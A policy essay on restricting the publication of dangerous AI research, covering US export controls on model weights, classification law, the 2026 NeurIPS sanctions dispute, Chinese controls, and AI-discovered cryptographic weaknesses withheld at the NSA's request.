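The team can also send its unpublished paper to a foreign journal. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) specifically addresses this case and requires no licence, because the author intends the paper for publication if the editors accept it.

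The student's case is called a "deemed export". Letting a foreign citizen in the United States see controlled technology or source code counts as sending it to that person's country. Permanent residents are exempt. The difficulty is limited to the secret notes, so the student can still take ordinary university courses and work on the parts of the project that the team intends to publish.

Whether the notes need a licence depends partly on their subject. US rules have controlled some tools and know-how for breaking into computers since 2022, so this team has more reason to worry than a team working on translation. Danger does matter in this part of the system, although the same notes might need a licence for one country and not another.

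The exclusion also has limits that universities can overlook. If a company lends the team controlled technology for the project, that technology stays controlled even though the results may be free of controls. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* adds that the exclusion doesn't cover controlled equipment, research conducted outside the United States, or collaborations with parties on the government's prohibited lists.

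These rules restrict a conversation with one student more tightly than a public release on the internet, which criminals can also access. The Corson panel's reason was that information freely available in the United States is also available abroad, so licensing it achieves little. This is a good reason not to control a paper after its publication, but it doesn't justify publishing a dangerous tool in the first place. Export rules leave that decision almost entirely to the team.

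### Model weights after the January 2025 rule

The United States briefly had a general export rule for model weights. In January 2025, the last month of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned computer chips.

The control applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the control exempted all open weights, as well as closed models less powerful than the best open ones. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could also export controlled weights without a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo.

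So the rule considered both what a model could do and who would receive it. It used computing power as a rough measure of capability and, like Tse and colleagues' scheme for open models, had a moving baseline. Each time someone published a stronger open model, the government would have stopped controlling every closed model weaker than it. A developer could also have escaped the control on a powerful model by publishing its weights, which cannot be undone.

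The rule never took practical effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced plans to withdraw it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) said that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". None of these objections is about whether the weights are dangerous.

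For 18 months the AI Diffusion Rule was neither enforced nor repealed. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule and had to go to Congress before taking effect. The firm considered the AI Diffusion Rule still legally in force. BIS rescinded most of it on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this removed the entry for model weights from the control list, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that it also removed a related rule on weights produced abroad.

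Model weights no longer have their own entry on the US control list. The November rule concentrates on hardware. Among other things, it requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Because this requirement depends on who receives the computing power, it could cover a Chinese hospital company training a model to read X-rays.

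The government can still control a particular model by writing to its developer. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on the company that receives it. The letter, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required a licence to transfer the Mythos or Fable models to any "foreign person" anywhere. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered transfers to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

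Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone, including Americans (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). About two weeks later, the Commerce Department let named organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). It then withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that a model would end up with the wrong users (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

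The choice of these two models suggests that the government was worried about what they could do. But the letter then required a licence for a Canadian nurse and not for an American fraudster, because it went by citizenship, which is a poor predictor of who would misuse a model.

The legal basis was also uncertain. The Harvard Law Review blog says it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends a prompt to its model and gets a reply. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that the weights of such models usually stay in the United States, so only access to the capability crosses a border. S&P Global (2026) reports that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

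A government can act quickly by sending a letter to one company, which matters when a dangerous model is already online. But a letter lacks most of what an outsider would need to judge whether the restriction was justified, such as published criteria and an independent review. Khawam notes that once a developer has published a model's weights, export rules can work only at other points.

### Classification, "born secret" research and the First Amendment

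Classification is the strictest limit, since it denies access to everyone without authorisation, Americans as well as foreigners. Shea (2003) describes it in *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* as the government's chosen means of limiting the spread of fundamental research results.

Classification covers only some AI research. Barack Obama's 2009 executive order on classification let officials classify only information that the government owned, produced, commissioned or controlled. It also forbade them to classify basic scientific research with no clear relation to national security. Officials could classify an attack tool that a laboratory built under a military contract, but not the same tool built by a start-up with its own money.

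Nuclear weapons are the exception, because under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor, information about designing them is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even someone who has never worked for the government. People call such information "born secret". In 1979 the government sued under the law, and a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked *The Progressive* from printing its article on the hydrogen bomb for several months. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so higher courts never decided whether the law was constitutional.

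Congress could write a similar law for AI. A narrow version might cover working designs for a model that helps people make pandemic pathogens. A law covering every method for training powerful models would be broad, like the categories in MIRI's draft treaty. Either version would bind private companies, which classification mostly doesn't do, and would restrict research based on its content. But a researcher could break the law by emailing an original idea to a colleague. Someone could also create secret information by accident if an AI system answered their question unexpectedly well.

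Any such law would be subject to the First Amendment, which protects scientific speech. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that block publication instead of punishing it afterwards. When the Supreme Court in 1971 let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he couldn't say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The judge in the *Progressive* case thought the hydrogen bomb article met that standard.

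Stewart's standard is close to a legal version of narrow limits, and is stricter than most. The word "direct" serves the same purpose as "directly misapplied" in biology, and "irreparable" accounts for the fact that publication can't be undone. Hardly any AI paper would meet the standard, since most harms from AI research depend on someone else's later decisions.

The First Amendment probably protects papers more strongly than tools. Courts in the encryption cases of the 1990s treated source code as speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. Nobody reads model weights that way, so a government lawyer could argue that restricting them regulates a machine rather than speech. The government can also avoid the constitutional objection by attaching conditions to its grants, or by asking researchers to accept review voluntarily, as the National Security Agency did with cryptographers.

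### NeurIPS and the sanctions list

Sanctions can keep a researcher out of a conference without anyone looking at the research. On 23 March 2026, NeurIPS published its 2026 conference handbook. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026) reports that the handbook claimed US law required the conference to reject submissions from sanctioned institutions. The handbook linked to a government search tool that covers several sanctions lists, including milder ones that don't forbid publishing papers by those listed.

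The policy would have excluded dozens of Chinese organisations, including the face-recognition companies Megvii and CloudWalk, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). It would also have excluded Huawei. China was very important to the conference by then. In 2025 it overtook the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the top contributor.

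Chinese scientific societies responded within days, according to *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. On 25 March the China Computer Federation urged researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS or reviewing for it, and threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues. The Chinese Association of Automation called for a boycott the next day.

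On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) said it would stop paying for scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026. Its *Statement* (2026) added that papers accepted there would no longer count as representative achievements in applications for CAST projects. National societies could still assess the papers' academic merit separately.

NeurIPS reversed the policy later that day, as Baptista reported for Reuters. NeurIPS (2026) apologised, blamed a miscommunication between its foundation and its lawyers, and said it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations.

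The corrected policy excludes only people and organisations on the US list of "Specially Designated Nationals", who face the heaviest sanctions, and their representatives and affiliates. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* explains that US law treats peer review, editing and publishing as services, which Americans may not provide to anyone on the list. (The page says the State Department keeps the list, but the Treasury keeps it.) The list is often used against militants and drug traffickers, though Global Times says it includes 873 Chinese entities.

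Some researchers outside China had objected too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced on 26 March that she wouldn't review papers for that year's conference. In The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls the original wording "pointless and self-destructive". Yasser Roudi of King's College London says the organisers could have told people whether they had asked the government for exemptions.

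The Wire China reported in April that CAST was keeping its position despite the apology, and that some Chinese scientists had decided not to submit papers because they feared it would look politically incorrect and harm their careers. CAST and other national bodies had also asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make the conferences more competitive.

A similar mistake happened in 2019. In May, the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that publishes many of the main computing journals, told its editors not to use Huawei employees as peer reviewers. Chinese researchers protested, and a Peking University professor resigned from two editorial boards. IEEE lifted the restriction within a week, after the department clarified the rules.

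The two cases involved different laws. IEEE was worried about export rules because reviewers see manuscripts before publication, but Huawei's staff could still submit papers. NeurIPS was worried about sanctions, and its policy would have turned the authors away. Both organisations went further than the law required, and both backed down within days.

The government has also narrowed such rules itself. In 2004, the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from countries under trade embargoes. The reversal let IEEE keep reviewing and copyediting work from Iran and Cuba.

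All these rules depended on who the researcher was. The first NeurIPS policy would have barred a Huawei employee's proof about how neural networks learn but let an unsanctioned company submit a ready-made hacking agent for review. Even if everyone had obeyed it, the policy would have been a poor safety measure, because the excluded authors could have posted their papers online the same day.

### China's limits on exports and its ethics review

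China also restricts AI exports, through its Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. In August 2020 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology added several AI technologies to the restricted part. These technologies included voice recognition and other interfaces for talking to machines, and systems that use data analysis to recommend personalised content. At the time, the American government was trying to force the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok, a video app that depends on such a recommendation system.

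In China, anyone who wants to export a restricted technology needs the government's approval before starting serious negotiations, and a licence before the transfer. The rules cover investment and technical cooperation as well as sales. In 2026 regulators barred two executives of the AI start-up Manus from leaving the country while reviewing the company's $2 billion sale to Meta, according to The News International's *China boycotts global AI conference following restrictions from US-sanctioned research entities*. One question was whether moving the team to Singapore had broken rules on investment, technology exports or national security.

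China's catalogue of controlled technologies restricts exports by subject, whatever the destination. It includes a recommendation system because the technology is valuable, though it is hardly a weapon. China's controls therefore share a weakness with many American ones, because commercial and strategic advantage can justify a limit without any clear danger. The controls China proposed in October 2026 on AI malware tools are closer to narrow limits because they apply to a specific harmful use.

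China also reviews the ethics of research before it begins. Its Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review, which ten government and party bodies issued in 2023, require universities, research institutes and companies to set up a review committee if their AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas. Some projects then need a second review by outside experts. The list of these projects has three entries that concern AI:

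- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms and applications able to mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for uses that carry risks to safety or health.

This is closer to the Fink committee's approach than to an export rule. The review is based on what a system could do and happens while researchers can still change the design. The entry on autonomous systems also includes accidents, which most American export rules do not cover.

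The entry on public opinion shows how a criterion about harm can become political. It could apply both to a program that floods social media with lies and to one that helps citizens organise a lawful complaint. Reviewers in a country that censors criticism of the government may have trouble telling the two apart, or may not want to. The measures govern whether and how research goes ahead, so they do not specify what a laboratory may publish once it has approval. Chinese companies have continued to publish the weights of their best models.

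### Should researchers limit collaboration with Chinese institutions?

Joint research passes on more knowledge than a published paper does. The Corson panel was most concerned about the "know-how" that visitors gain through long-term participation in a project. In AI research, this includes knowing which experiments failed and how to fix a failing training run. A Chinese partner may also be unable to keep that knowledge from the state, because China's 2017 intelligence law obliges organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. Universities also had good reason to be wary of developing face recognition with Megvii and CloudWalk after the American government restricted exports to both companies, accusing them of helping to monitor Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang.

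Supporters of limits also argue that the United States shouldn't help China, its rival. Morrison Foerster describes US chip controls since 2022 as part of an effort to limit Chinese companies' ability to develop frontier AI for both military and civilian purposes. The rivalry argument would justify secrecy about almost any useful result, so it can't support a narrow limit on safety grounds, and supporters must defend it as foreign policy.

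The main objection to government limits is that the United States could lose much from them and often has little to protect. In 1982 the panel could assume that American science was generally ahead of Soviet science, and even then it preferred "security by accomplishment" to security by secrecy. In 2025, authors based in China led 40% of the 40,000 articles published by the Association for Computing Machinery, twice the share in 2020. Delip Rao of the University of Pennsylvania told The Wire China that Western researchers had invented the basic design of today's models, but innovations from DeepSeek and Alibaba had changed other industry practices.

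The United States also relies on Chinese researchers who move there. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the country was still good at keeping the top Chinese-born AI researchers it already had, but that more of China's talented researchers seemed to be staying in China from the start. The think tank cautions that its data on this are limited.

Collaboration is already shrinking, partly because researchers are more cautious than any rule requires. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that joint Chinese and American work on AI peaked in 2019. Ren Mengye of New York University, who handled communications for NeurIPS in 2025, says people now worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. Flynn and colleagues' figures on doctoral students and productivity suggest how much harm this kind of fear can do.

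Separation could also make dangerous research harder to control. If Chinese and American researchers go to separate conferences, each side's organisers can set terms for only about half the field, and a team with a risky paper can submit it to the more lenient side. Separation also hinders work on preventing accidents, which benefits both countries because Americans are safer when a Chinese laboratory learns how to contain an unreliable agent, and vice versa.

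These arguments count heavily against limits based on nationality alone, but much less against refusing a particular project with a particular partner. An American university could reasonably decline to build a network-attack agent with a Chinese military institute while working with Tsinghua on ways to detect deception in language models. The agent has a clear misuse that the institute would be likely to attempt, whereas both universities would want the other to have the results of the deception research.

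Cases are harder when the danger is clear but the partner seems harmless, such as a civilian university that wants to study the same attack agent. A reviewer would learn very little from the university's nationality, and would need to know who funds the laboratory, who else can use its computers, and whether the American team would give the same material to a university in France. If the team would not, the tool itself may be too dangerous to share this way, and the team should restrict it for everyone.

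## Attacks on encryption as a test of the criteria

Cryptography is the mathematics of keeping messages secret and proving who sent them. It is a hard test for narrow limits on publication because cryptographers decide which systems to trust by publishing attacks on them. People trust a system more if it survives, but a successful attack on one already in use could let a spy read private messages or a criminal forge a bank transfer. The US government has tried to slow such research twice, among academics in the late 1970s and at AI companies in 2026.

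### How the NSA tried to limit academic research

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects the American government's own. It dominated cryptography until the 1970s, when banks and other businesses began to need encryption and university researchers began to design it. According to Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, the agency worried that published research might lead foreign governments to adopt codes it couldn't break, show them that their existing codes were weak, or expose American codes. Code equipment also stays in service for a long time. Some machines in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and the agency was designing others to last until 2030.

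*Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) reports that the NSA began by asserting in 1975 that only it could legally fund cryptography research. Lawyers at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which was also funding such work, found no basis for this claim. The foundation later agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment, but it wouldn't accept objections without reasons.

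In 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineering society IEEE, warning that papers at a coming symposium might break the arms-export laws. He gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The agency's director, Admiral B. R. Inman, denied trying to suppress the research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead, but Stanford's lawyers told one graduate student that the university might not pay to defend a student, so the student's adviser presented the paper instead.

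That same year George Davida, of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied to patent an encryption device. The Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It gave no reason or end date and did not explain how to appeal. After protests, the government withdrew the order in June 1978.

Justice Department lawyers had advised a month earlier that the arms-export rules were unconstitutional where they stopped private scientists from disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. Their memo wasn't binding, and the NSA kept looking for other ways to restrict disclosure. In 1980 it objected to NSF grants for Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of RSA, an encryption system still in wide use. The NSA thought publishing their likely results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that they ask it for funding. The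 NSF funded both anyway, but Adleman's grant required him to submit any potentially classifiable results before publication and wait up to 60 days for a review.

### The Public Cryptography Study Group

At Inman's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The NSA proposed making it a crime by law to publish certain cryptographic work without a licence if the work was likely to have "a discernible adverse impact on the national security". Pierce notes that the proposals didn't define which information they covered.

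The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it couldn't judge how much secrecy the country needed. Its members had no security clearances and didn't plan to get them. They also thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

*Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (Denning, 1981), published in the computing journal *Communications of the ACM*, recommended that the NSA invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes, cuts or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Taking part would be voluntary, and authors could ignore the agency's advice.

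Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He argued that reviewers would struggle to tell basic research from knowledge directly applicable to a real system. He also feared that voluntary review would become compulsory, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary.

Accounts conflict on what happened next. Wallerstein reports that the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers by 1982 and found national security problems in only two, which it resolved to everyone's satisfaction. Pierce says the system failed, and quotes a judgement from a 1982 book that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. Both accounts could be partly right. Cryptographers were publishing fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 reviews are too many for researchers to have been boycotting the system, but some did want nothing to do with the agency, including one who turned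 down an NSF grant for fear that the NSA would control his work.

The NSA wasn't satisfied either. It worried that a "blockbuster" paper could slip through, especially when a journal was reviewing it at the same time. The agency later threatened to enforce restrictive laws if researchers didn't cooperate.

Pierce also compares earlier voluntary systems, and the comparison supports the idea that people are likelier to obey narrow rules. American press censorship in the First World War largely failed because publications outside the system printed the information. A 1954 scheme to stop businesses from sending unclassified strategic data abroad also did badly. But journalists generally complied in the Second World War, when the government issued a narrow code that named the types of military information to withhold. (The country was also at war, which presumably helped.)

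Wallerstein doubted that other fields could copy the cryptography system. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, few dangerous papers and a government agency, the NSA, that understood the work. The NSA's expertise still matters in 2026, but the agency can no longer follow the field by reading a few dozen academics' manuscripts. Some of the most important results now come from unreleased AI models inside private companies.

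### Two findings that Anthropic published

Quantum computers could break much of today's encryption if anyone builds large enough ones. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore sets "post-quantum" standards meant to withstand them. HAWK, a system for digital signatures, was a candidate for a future standard and had survived two years of expert review.

On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with a researcher who wasn't an expert in that kind of cryptography, found the attack in 60 hours using about $100,000 of computing. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and sent advance copies to the government and industry before publishing the full paper with demonstration code. Nobody was using HAWK to protect anything,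 and its designers withdrew it the day after publication, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*.

Anthropic's next results were about lattices, the grids of points on which several post-quantum standards are based. The company shared draft papers with outside cryptographers on 16 November and also gave the drafts to the government. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards*, cryptographers also heard about the findings at an invitation-only meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

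Anthropic published four papers on 30 November. The same day, 21 cryptographers who had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) released *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It concludes that the new attack would take vastly more computation against the current standards than the best attacks already known, which are themselves far from practical. The new attack would also need a large quantum computer. The group advised organisations to keep moving to the post-quantum standards, because delay would leave them relying on weaker systems.

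The findings still mattered to specialists. Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in the type of lattice that the standards use and raised its confidence in another type.

### Two weeks of secrecy and a panic

The lattice papers were secret for only 14 days before Anthropic published them, but by then rumours had spread. On 26 November *Nature* ran an explainer about a rumoured breakthrough against internet encryption. Three days later an Anthropic engineer shared a link to CIRG's new website, and people took the group's existence as a sign of disaster. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) finds it ironic that a group set up to give calm advice added to the speculation.

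Several people blamed the delay. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had received a copy of the research early, asks in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) why Anthropic left it to "random folks like me" to reassure cryptocurrency owners. Elliot Glazer, quoted by Mowshowitz, said that everyone who had kept the secret for weeks had caused unnecessary panic. Knodel instead blames the breathless commentary and thinks people should have waited for the disclosure.

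A short delay was reasonable because Anthropic needed outsiders to check whether its attack endangered real systems. But as soon as the cryptographers agreed that the coming papers posed no practical threat, the company could have said so publicly. This would have helped attackers very little.

Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* (2026) recommends short, dated public assessments that separate what experts know from what remains confidential, and explain what people should do. It compares them with astronomers' updates on an asteroid in February 2025, when the European Space Agency lowered its estimate of the chance of an impact from 2.8% to 0.001% over a week. Cryptographers can also publish and revise their conclusions, even when they can't publish their evidence as astronomers can.

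### The weaknesses that companies withheld

On 2 December, American security agencies warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. They said the advances posed no immediate, widespread threat, but the NSA urged faster migration to post-quantum systems for national security networks. The next day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed a discovery separate from the lattice papers. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as calling the discovery new and valid, but Whitehouse wouldn't identify the affected algorithms.

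Three days after the American warning, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

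The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They also brought forward their own switch to those standards by several years, to the first half of 2027. The earlier date shows that the companies take the problem seriously, but outsiders can't judge from it how serious the problem is.

### The pause the NSA requested

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had already asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises the story, the agency made the request some weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. Neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied this.

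According to the Financial Times, as cited in HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the NSA's request followed a discovery other than the published one. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making much faster progress than expected. They had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

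VandeHei says it is unclear whether all the companies paused. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) treats the joint statement as apparent confirmation that encryption tests were continuing. But the statement describes testing in general terms. A company that had stopped most of its work and left the rest to a small team approved by the NSA could have described its testing the same way.

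A pause goes further than withholding a paper, because it stops researchers from finding things out. The 1981 system left them free to investigate whatever they liked and reviewed only what they wrote. But a thief who copies an AI company's files may get a complete attack that the company never intended to publish. The NSA's request for a small team can therefore be a sensible security measure, even if the case for stopping the research is weak.

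### Goldwasser's argument against slowing research

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, because nobody can assume that mathematical results will stay within one country or a few AI laboratories. She accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous discoveries carefully, particularly when others need time to respond, but she distinguishes this from slowing discovery itself.

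Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and her article says so. Anthropic and OpenAI, which cite her in their statement, also have an interest in continuing their research.

Some evidence supports her argument. Two rival companies found weaknesses separately, though they haven't said whether these were the same ones. A model supervised by a non-expert broke HAWK. If neither company had looked for weaknesses, the NSA could not have warned anyone in December on the basis of their findings.

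Her argument is weaker on timing. A pause, like any restriction that eventually fails, could still give defenders time and reduce the chance of theft in the meantime. But organisations can replace their systems while research continues.

### Scoring the three cases

A reviewer can compare the three sets of findings on severity, deployment, availability elsewhere and the time needed for repair.

| | HAWK | Lattice papers | Withheld weaknesses |
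|---|---|---|---|
| What the company made public | Full paper and code | Four full papers | A statement naming no system |
| Severity | No victims, since nobody relied on it | None at the key sizes in use | Possibly very high, but outsiders can't tell |
| Deployment | None | Organisations are adopting the standards | In use now |
| Availability elsewhere | Others with a similar model could find it | Better attacks already exist, though none is practical | Two companies found weaknesses separately |
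| Time needed for repair | None | No urgent repair | Months for some companies, years for many others |
| Decision | Publish | Publish | Withhold the methods |

The tests for clear misuse produce firm results in all three cases. With HAWK, an attacker had nothing to attack, and publication stopped people from adopting a weak system. Waiting a few weeks for its designers to check the result did little harm. The lattice attack removed no obstacle for anyone, because it doesn't work and is less effective than older methods that also fail.

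The methods withheld in December are a clear case for restriction if the companies and governments have described them accurately. Spies and criminals would want the methods, the encryption systems are in use, and publication would supply the mathematics needed to attack them. Using the methods may still take a lot of computing power, which would exclude petty criminals but not a wealthy state. A court might not be able to order such secrecy, however, because the danger isn't immediate.

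A weakness in an old system that some people still use would be harder to judge. A warning would give them a reason to replace it, but publishing a complete method could harm those who couldn't do so quickly. Whether to publish the method would depend on who still used the system and what for. The company should publish if the only remaining users were hobbyists with old equipment, but wait if a hospital needed a year to replace its devices.

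### How long to withhold

The joint statement gives no date or condition for releasing the methods. One option is the first half of 2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish switching, but most organisations will take longer. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes a June memo that sets deadlines for federal agencies. They must protect key exchange in their most important systems by the end of 2030 and signatures in those systems by the end of 2031. The deadline for the remaining systems is 2035.

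Commey's model of a head start, with invented figures, illustrates how much a defender's speed matters. If attackers need a year on average to find an equivalent method and the companies never publish, a defender who takes six months on average to switch has a 67% chance of finishing first, while one who takes four years has a 20% chance. Withholding the methods therefore protects well-run companies much better than it protects slow agencies and small hospitals. Extending the secrecy to 2035 wouldn't change those chances, because they already assume that the companies never publish.

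Even a completed switch to new encryption can't protect copies of data that adversaries already have. AP's *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. If the withheld weaknesses affect encryption and not just signatures, publishing them in 2031 could expose medical records or diplomatic messages that someone copied in 2026.

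The criteria therefore justify withholding the methods now but include no rule for when to stop. Waiting until old secrets lose their value could take decades, and other researchers would almost certainly have found the weaknesses by then. Waiting only until the biggest companies are protected would leave everyone else exposed. The companies withholding the methods could at least set a date to review the decision, and agree to reconsider early if someone else publishes a similar attack or criminals begin using one.

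They could also release some information sooner. Naming the affected algorithms would help organisations decide what to replace first, though it would also show attackers where to look. Some clues are already public. According to Mowshowitz's timeline, Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they were moving away from one algorithm. Attackers may take that announcement as a hint, rightly or wrongly.

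### Who may check the claim

Outside cryptographers read Anthropic's lattice papers and published a signed assessment, but the findings are still hard to verify. Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits told the Wall Street Journal that nobody can run the attack because the necessary quantum computers don't exist. Checking ordinary attacks can be slow too. In July, two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month gaining confidence in an attack on a weakened version of a common encryption system, which Claude had produced in a week.

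The only public evidence for the December findings is statements by the companies and two governments. The NCSC learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, and Whitehouse said that questions about who had made the discovery, and why its details were secret, were "for NSA".

The NSA has the expertise to check, but it could also use weaknesses to read foreign messages, which gives it a reason unrelated to public safety to keep them secret. In 1980 it openly worried about losing that ability. Its behaviour in December suggests it put defence first, because each organisation that switches systems is one less target for the agency. Outsiders still can't tell whether it wanted more secrecy than defenders needed.

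CIRG wants AI companies to share which systems they tried to attack, how hard they tried and which systems withstood the attacks. Coin Insider reports that Chris Peikert, a member of the group, had already asked companies to publish failed attacks and give academics access to their strongest models. This would let cryptographers judge which systems to trust. But during a period of secrecy, a full list of the systems that withstood attack would also reveal which ones had been broken.

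A confidential panel, like the one Vishwarupe and colleagues want for NeurIPS, could report publicly on whether the secrecy was still justified. The 1981 appeal committee is a useful model because the president's science adviser would have chosen most of its members, so the NSA couldn't have outvoted them. A panel today would also need access to classified material, which the Study Group never had. That could be hard to arrange, since academics who accepted security clearances might no longer be free to publish their own research on the same systems.
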